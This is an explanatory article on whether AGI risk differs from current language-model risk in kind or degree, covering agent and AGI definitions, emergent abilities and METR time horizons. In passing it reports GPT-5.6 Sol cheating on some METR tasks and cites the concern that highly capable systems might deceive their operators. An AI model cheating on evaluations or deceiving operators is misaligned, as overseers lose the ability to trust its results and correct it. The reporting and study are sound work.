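# Large language models and AGI: does the risk differ in kind or in degree?

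## What separates a language model, an agent and AGI?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. LLMs are the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, and several companies have said they intend to build one. An AI agent falls between the two. It is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it takes many steps towards a goal without being told each one.

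Researchers disagree about whether the dangers of AGI would differ from those of present language models in kind or only in degree. Some argue that AGI would be dangerous in a new way because it would plan over long periods, choose its own goals and targets, and act in the world, whereas a language model only produces text. Others argue that these capacities develop gradually and that today's agents already have each of them to some extent. Lawmakers may need rules for agentic systems that don't apply to chatbots if the difference is one of kind, but may be able to extend existing rules if it is one of degree. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the terms "language model", "agent" and "AGI" differently.

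### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". A small program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. A few hundred repetitions produce a page of text. During training, the developer adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Predicting well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, often by writing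 out its reasoning before the answer.

On its own, a language model affects the world only through the people who read its text. It also retains nothing between conversations, because its weights stay fixed after training and its only record of earlier exchanges is the text in its input.

An agent wraps the model in a second program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. Suppose a user wants to book a tennis court for Saturday. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as a web browser. The model still outputs text, but the harness treats text in a fixed format as a command, for instance to open the sports centre's booking page. The harness carries out the command, adds the contents of the page to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the harness reaches a limit. If the job is too long to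 fit in the input, the harness saves notes to a file or replaces earlier steps with a summary. The harness changes the system's affordances, meaning what its access allows it to do, without altering the model's weights.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, show how much the surrounding program, or harness, matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on a set of puzzle games without instructions was 62.7% when the harness carried forward only the model's own notes, and 99.9% when it also preserved the model's reasoning between requests. In another set-up, Astra could run its own code, and for one maze game it wrote a route finder, combat rules and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize advises reading those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and many other claims about what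 "a model" can do should be read with the same caution.

The model and the harness are not completely separate, because developers also train models for this kind of work. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra to stay within the user's intent, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The word "agent" is much older than language models, and its definitions vary in how much they require. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven of them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser adds the much stronger condition that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its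 own agenda". A program that books a court for someone else does not obviously meet that condition, even if it chooses the court or how to book it by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel settle on a definition between these two, in which an agent performs complex goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control but need not have beliefs or desires like a person's.

### Definitions of AGI

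Definitions of AGI differ on which property matters most. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it is generality, and that language models had already reached AGI because they can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, accept that generality is crucial but also require a measure of performance. Their scale has five grades for general systems: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th), Exceptional (99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A system earns a grade by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging, and they think Competent best matches what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

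Their scheme has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't determine which one people use, so a very capable system could still serve as a consultant that works only on request. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with Exceptional AGI. Companies already sell systems that complete jobs from start to finish, but the top level also assumes that the AI stays aligned without continuous oversight and consults people at the right moments, and current products do not clearly meet that standard.

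METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-manual work, perform it as well as an expert, and carry a complicated project through several months. A system could match the median professional at most separate tasks, and so count as Competent, yet fail METR's test because its errors accumulate over a long project. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes independence part of the definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

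How AGI is defined directly affects whether the risk differs in kind or in degree. Under the charter's wording, AGI differs from a chatbot in autonomy by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. If autonomy is measured separately from capability, as Morris and colleagues propose, then designers and users decide how independently a general system runs, and they can decide well or badly at any level of capability.

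When Astra came out, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he believed AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, which reserves the term for systems that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can, declined to apply it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied the term by a lower standard.

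### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel break agency into four properties and rate each on a scale from 0 to 5, rather than setting a single threshold. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the power to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity covers the number of subgoals, the trade-offs between them and the length of the plan. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

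| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task | Minor effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Minor effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal, longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
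| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Minor physical effects, substantial ones through people, or near-full control of a simulation | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or comprehensive ones through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | The majority of human cognitive domains |
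| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical effects | Generates its own goals without bound and interprets vague objectives | Every human cognitive task |

The efficacy column combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so near-total control of a game ranks no higher than a small effect on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not treat the top of every scale as a goal. They consider full autonomy, in which the person in charge has lost control, undesirable unless other limits contain the system.

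They then profile four systems: the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language-model systems differ by one level on three dimensions and have the same level of generality. ChatGPT-3.5 needed a person to start each task and check the result, and it could influence the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a browser, send requests to other software and carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute its higher goal complexity to stronger reasoning. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a stronger model and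 also had more tools, comparing the profiles cannot show how much the tools alone contributed. ARC Prize's trial provides better evidence of that contribution because it tested the same model in two harnesses.

Waymo's row shows that a system can be autonomous without being general. The car acts with less supervision than Claude did, and its actions have greater physical consequences, but it can only drive.

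Both language-model profiles date from 2025 and describe systems that developers have since surpassed. Public descriptions of Astra, a 2026 agent, are enough for a rough rating. Its autonomy is at level 3, or level 4 for bounded jobs. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) says it can carry work from start to finish and adapt when the user changes the requirements midway. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also booking a tennis court. Its goal complexity is clearly level 4, with a trace of level 5 because the ARC Prize games require the player to infer the objective, though inferring an objective set by a designer falls short of generating one. Generality is the most disputed rating, between 3 and 4. The AGI Society's list includes four tests of computer use and agent work on which OpenAI reports scores between 41.4% and 72.6%.

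Efficacy is harder to rate because the scale has no category for much of what modern agents do. Its middle category covers systems that affect the physical world through human intermediaries, and its highest covers systems that handle tangible objects. An agent that pays an invoice or breaks into a server fits neither. OpenAI has put Astra at the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, which Axios summarizes as potentially being able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. With that access, level 4 seems fair, but the same weights behind a plain chat window would drop to level 2.

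A step on these numbered scales can be a difference in kind rather than degree. Going from level 3 to level 4 of goal complexity means handling more subgoals and harder trade-offs between them. Level 5 adds the ability to generate goals, which may be a different kind of ability.

### Three meanings of "a difference in kind"

Someone who says that AGI differs in kind from a language model may mean any of three things. The first is that a measured ability jumps, so that a larger or newer system's score breaks sharply from the trend. The second is that the system has a new capacity, such as generating goals that nobody supplied. The third is that the risk needs a different safeguard or a different threat model (an account of who or what could cause harm and how).

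A jump in measured ability, a new ability and a need for new precautions can each occur without the other two, as a family with a growing dog might find. Suppose the puppy fetches a ball one time in ten on Friday and nine times in ten on Sunday. Its measured ability has jumped, but it could already fetch, and nobody needs a new precaution. Over the next few months it learns to offer a paw, which it could not do at all when it arrived. It succeeds once in fifty tries, then five times, then twenty, so the ability is new but develops gradually, and it requires no new precaution either. The dog has also nipped at visitors since its first day. The habit never changes and the dog gains the same small amount of weight each week, but at forty kilos the nip that people used to laugh at can put a child in hospital. The dog now needs a muzzle, although no ability jumped and no new one appeared.

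Arguments about AI often conflate these claims. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high benchmark score shows that a model performs well on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that it has a different category of intelligence. Her objection counts against inferring a new capacity from a jump in scores, but it does not weaken the case for new safeguards. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities without waiting for anyone to settle whether the model was AGI.

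Morris and colleagues see ability as a matter of degree but still expect the source of danger to change. Below the Expert grade, they expect risks to come mostly from what people do with AI, whether maliciously or by accident. They place most concerns about extreme risk at the Exceptional and Superhuman grades, where a system might deceive its operators to reach a badly specified goal.

For a regulator, the claim about safeguards matters most, and a poorly chosen term can undermine a law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that covers 101 definitions of advanced AI, distinguishes definitions that help people build the technology from those that help them study its effects or regulate it. It warns of "governance misspecification", in which a law uses a term as a proxy for the harm it is meant to prevent, and the term stops matching that harm. In the 1990s, US export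 controls initially defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips passed that threshold through ordinary progress, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade. A law that took effect once a system "became AGI" could have the same problem, and in September 2026 evaluators could not agree on whether any system had already done so.

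## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

If abilities jump as models grow, a company could train a model slightly larger than its last one and find that it can do something dangerous that nobody had thought to test for. If abilities rise smoothly, evaluators have a better chance of seeing the danger in advance. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which happens. Some of the jumps they argued over came from the way people score a model's answers, and others from real changes inside the model.

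### Scaling and emergent abilities

Developers can scale up a language model by giving it more parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), training it on more text, or using more computation to train it. They count computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. As these quantities increase, the model's average loss falls so regularly that researchers describe it with a formula called a scaling law. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

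In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted that scaling laws had held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but that scores on particular tasks often did not follow them. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' scores.

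One example is a test of short sums. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports results for three-digit addition alone. Accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

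Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can judge if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how hard it was to distinguish a limit of design from a limit of size. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion parameters, without that change. It scored above chance, so the original design had been adequate.

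### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation for most of these results. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives a mark only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the model's score is about p^L. A small, steady rise in p can then produce a steep rise in the score. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which every step has to be right, such as one with 30 steps:

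| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 97% |

The middle column shows that the model was simply making fewer mistakes. The last column alone would suggest that it had suddenly learned to do the job between the second row and the fourth.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets 80% of steps right finishes the whole job about once in 800 tries, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems and appear to lack the ability altogether.

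Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this against real models. They rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. The answers were the same, but the sharp rise in scores became gradual. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on the strict measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the reported emergent abilities. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that larger models do perform better, but that no evidence yet shows they are more than the sum of their parts.

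Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that strict scoring of long answers could hide gradual progress, and they found that loss improved in small models even when their scores did not. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because some of the jumps they found were on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

The reply also has weaknesses. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. If a model's errors cluster on the same hard problems, it will complete more jobs than p^L predicts. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also object to the cutoff in the BIG-Bench analysis, which counted a rise as emergent only if its "emergence score" exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%,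 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, so the jump to 90% would not count as emergent.

### What has survived the reply

Several jumps remain even under a continuous measure, so scoring doesn't explain all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters repeatedly during training. On some tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then climbed. The same pattern appeared when they measured the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which allows partial credit. Loss was a better predictor than model size of when performance would start to climb, so a small model trained for long enough could reach that point too. But the survey cites later work in which two models had the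 same loss and very different abilities, so the relationship is not universal.

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance, because training begins from random weights. Developers can rarely afford to train the same large model twice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size on addition, then tested them on longer numbers than any they had seen. At many sizes, most models either had clearly learned a general method or had clearly not, with few in between. The proportion that had learned one rose gradually with model size.

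If one training run in five succeeds at one size and four in five succeed at the next, a developer that trains a single model at each size will probably see a failure followed by a success. The developer may conclude that the ability needs the larger size, even though some models of the smaller size would learn it too. There was still a minimum size, because models with a single layer never learned the general method, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

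Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they partly reset an existing language model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure. The jump is real but hardly alarming, because the groups differed mostly in whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The unsuccessful runs scored near zero because they gave no valid answer, and many of the others did little better than guessing.

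The clearest evidence of a change inside the network comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied Pythia, a family of small models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one task, the model saw a string of digits, then the same string with its last digit missing, and had to supply that digit. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for thousands of training steps, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens the network uses to predict the next one, and at the same point in training, several of them began to use the matching place in the first string.

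Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, without changing anything else. The earlier version recovered most of the missing performance, so the patterns helped cause the new ability. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average. All ten training runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some runs of the smaller models never did. These models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks were very simple, so the experiment cannot show that planning or hacking would appear in the same way.

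Other work points to gradual change. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Individual models could still have gained abilities suddenly. If they did so at different sizes, their average score would rise gradually.

Other researchers think the dispute about curves is misplaced. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose test the survey adopts, hold that an ability is emergent only if someone can identify a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains it. By that standard the copying patterns in Pythia are a good candidate, but most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed remain untested. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, requires only that an ability belong to the network as a whole and to no single neuron. Recognising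 a cat would qualify, even if the network had learned to do it very slowly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the question as open. It accepts that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. In its example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people asked them to work step by step, with no increase in model size. The evidence no longer supports the strong claim that every jump is an illusion, or the idea that each ability appears at one fixed model size.

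### A steady index and a steep benchmark

The same contrast appears in recent measurements of the best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the highest score had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the release two years earlier of the first "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before then.

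Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, follow a very different pattern. ARC Prize designed the games so that people can solve them, and the best AI score around the release in March 2026 was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September with the simpler of its two harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 99.9%, but that score came from the more complex harness, so it isn't comparable with the others.

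Both results can be right because they measure different things. A single benchmark usually gives an S-shaped curve. Scores stay flat while nearly every problem is too hard, rise steeply once many become solvable at about the same time, and flatten again when few problems remain. An index combines benchmarks of different difficulty, so scores on some are rising while others have levelled off or have yet to rise. Baherwani and colleagues saw something like this inside a single model, where the total loss on an artificial task fell in separate steps, one for each part of the rule the model had to learn. The steps were visible because the rule had only 16 parts, and with thousands the loss would appear to fall smoothly.

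The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is also more regular than it looks. Expressed as odds, the scores of 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7% are 1 to 199, about 1 to 2.3, and about 1.7 to 1. The odds grew about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, or roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and the odds are only a rough guide because the benchmark rewards using few moves as well as winning. But the figures are consistent with very fast, fairly steady progress from near zero between March and September, without a sudden break.

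That would have been little help to a forecaster in March, who had only a score near zero. A trend becomes visible once scores have risen well above zero, and by then a fast one may continue for only a few more months.

Progress has also been less steady than the index's straight trend line suggests. The record rose by 6 points in the three months between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, but by only 2 in the next three and a half months. The slope itself changed in 2024, at about the time developers adopted a new training method. Models trained without it improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so larger size alone does not explain the pace.

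### Does more quantity bring a new quality?

People who expect steady growth to end in a sudden transformation sometimes compare it to filling a lake. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes the usual version, in which someone adds water to an empty Lake Michigan, doubling the amount every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see, but by year 80 the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full.

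Brookings calls the comparison misleading. Exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite system, and it might stop long before AI becomes transformative. The article argues that this was already happening, since extra data and computation were bringing smaller returns and the newer reasoning models had improved only in science, mathematics, logic and coding. It also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

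Brookings is right that two years of growth do not show that a third will follow. But its particular forecast has done badly, because the index kept rising at about the same rate for more than a year after the article appeared, and the gains on ARC-AGI-3 came in unfamiliar games. Brookings had a stronger case for doubting that size would be enough, since progress among models without reasoning training has been less than half as fast.

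Even if growth stops before a new ability appears, further growth might still have produced it. The experiments on small models suggest that greater size does sometimes lead to new abilities, since larger networks more reliably learned an attention pattern that made a new task possible. But the table of 30 steps shows that a much higher score need not mean a new ability. A model that goes from 4% to 74% on a long job may be doing exactly what it did before, with fewer mistakes. Telling these cases apart requires examining the model as well as its score, and the same difficulty arises with METR's time horizons, the subject of the next section.

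### What a curve can show about risk

Measures that give partial credit are better for forecasting an ability, because they reveal progress while the strict score is still at zero. The strict score is often better for judging how much harm a system could do today. If a cyberattack needs 30 correct steps, getting 29 right achieves nothing. Improving accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 4% to 74%, which is a real increase in danger for the company that owns the server. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how such a rise could be predicted, but they did not show that it would be harmless.

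A low score can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose an attack succeeds 4% of the time and nothing stops the attacker from trying again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 87%. By contrast, a 74% success rate would be useless in a system that must not fail, such as one that pays wages. The same score can therefore mean high risk in one setting and little practical value in another.

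One failed test does not prove that a model of that size can't have an ability. Another training run at the same size might have produced it, or the same model might succeed with a better prompt or harness. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by recording success on each step, using enough problems to detect rare successes, and trying several harnesses. Repeating the training would also help, but few companies can afford that for their largest models.

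A sharp rise in a model's score is weak evidence of danger. Suddenly learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format is harmless, but gradual improvement at finding software flaws could reach the point where existing defences fail, without any sudden jump in scores. That point depends on the defences and on what the system can access, and a graph of model size against score shows neither.

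Most of these graphs also leave out propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. A test of hacking skill measures whether a model can break into a server when told to. Two models with the same score could behave very differently when nobody has asked them to break in.

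## Is long-horizon planning a new capacity or better reliability?

In March 2023 the best language model could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. Three years later the best model could do the same for tasks that take about 12 hours. People who worry about an AI that plans over months often cite this growth. Longer tasks might require a new ability, such as thinking ahead or changing course when a plan fails. Or they might require only the abilities that short tasks do, used with fewer mistakes, in which case today's agents lack only the accuracy for a month-long plan.

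### How METR measures a time horizon

The figures come from METR, which uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task that a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

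METR next fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

where P is the chance of success on a task of length t, α depends on the model's ability, and β is the rate at which its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which P equals 0.5. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

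A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from the three technical fields and the people who set the times were new to each project, as a freelancer would be.

A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new bug that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

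### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) published the first five values below in January, using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
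| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March, so the January values are not exactly comparable with the later ones. In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

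The intervals widen because METR has too few long tasks. To measure a model, it needs tasks the model can do and harder ones the model can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the latest values: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

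A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

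### Can fewer mistakes explain longer horizons?

METR leaned towards reliability as the explanation when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills each action needs.

Sinha and colleagues worked out what follows in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper. As with the 30-step job, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives

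n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can manage at a 50% success rate is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If developers halved the error rate every seven months, METR would see horizons double every seven months even if no model gained a new ability.

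Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving the model the plan. In each round, the model had to look up words in a list and add the matching numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for more rounds, even when the smaller ones made almost no mistakes in the first round. But accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in their context. Larger models still had this problem, but training a model to reason before it answered largely fixed it.

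The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a related account in 2025 after examining METR's data. He suggested that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

### Testing the constant failure rate

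If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's account, any model's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR's measurements, shown in minutes in the table, are far from this ratio. The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks and include the GPT-5 values that tdo (2025) gives in *tdko's Shortform*. The last row uses the enlarged set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
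|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 56 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 231 | 70 |

The prediction is nearly twice the actual value for the two OpenAI models and more than three times the actual value for the two Claude models. These agents fail surprisingly often on short tasks, given how well they do on long ones.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about one task in 32.

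A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons about as large as the measured one. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout any given task, but its 50% horizon is 20 hours on the easier 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Over all the tasks together, its 50% horizon is about 5 hours 16 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, close to what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The measured gap therefore doesn't rule out a constant failure rate within each kind of task, though many other mixtures would fit equally well, so the match isn't evidence for these particular groups.

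Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, letting the data determine how difficulty depends on the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Three of the measured 80% horizons in the table are less precise than they appear, because they lie close to the end of this flat stretch, where a small change in ability can change the horizon a lot.

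The flat stretch fits poorly with Ord's account, because a 30-minute task has 15 times as many minutes in which to fail as a 2-minute one. The time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error.

Results from real work also contradict a single constant failure rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it to 21%. The kind of work made more difference than the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve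 models to users.

So the simplest version of the reliability account is wrong, but a version with a different failure rate for each kind of task could still be right. That version leaves much unexplained. When GPT-5 fails at a task six times out of six, and the task isn't faulty, the model probably lacked something it needed, perhaps a fact, a technique or the ability to plan. A model's horizon can grow because it fails less often on tasks it could already do, or because it starts to solve tasks it never solved before, and the published number is the same in both cases.

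### What planning adds

Planning includes choosing an early step for the sake of a later one, revising the plan when circumstances change, and recovering from mistakes. Someone cooking dinner, for example, turns the oven on before chopping the vegetables so it has time to heat, changes the sauce if there is no cream, and starts the onions again if they burn. A person who follows a recipe without making a mistake does none of this.

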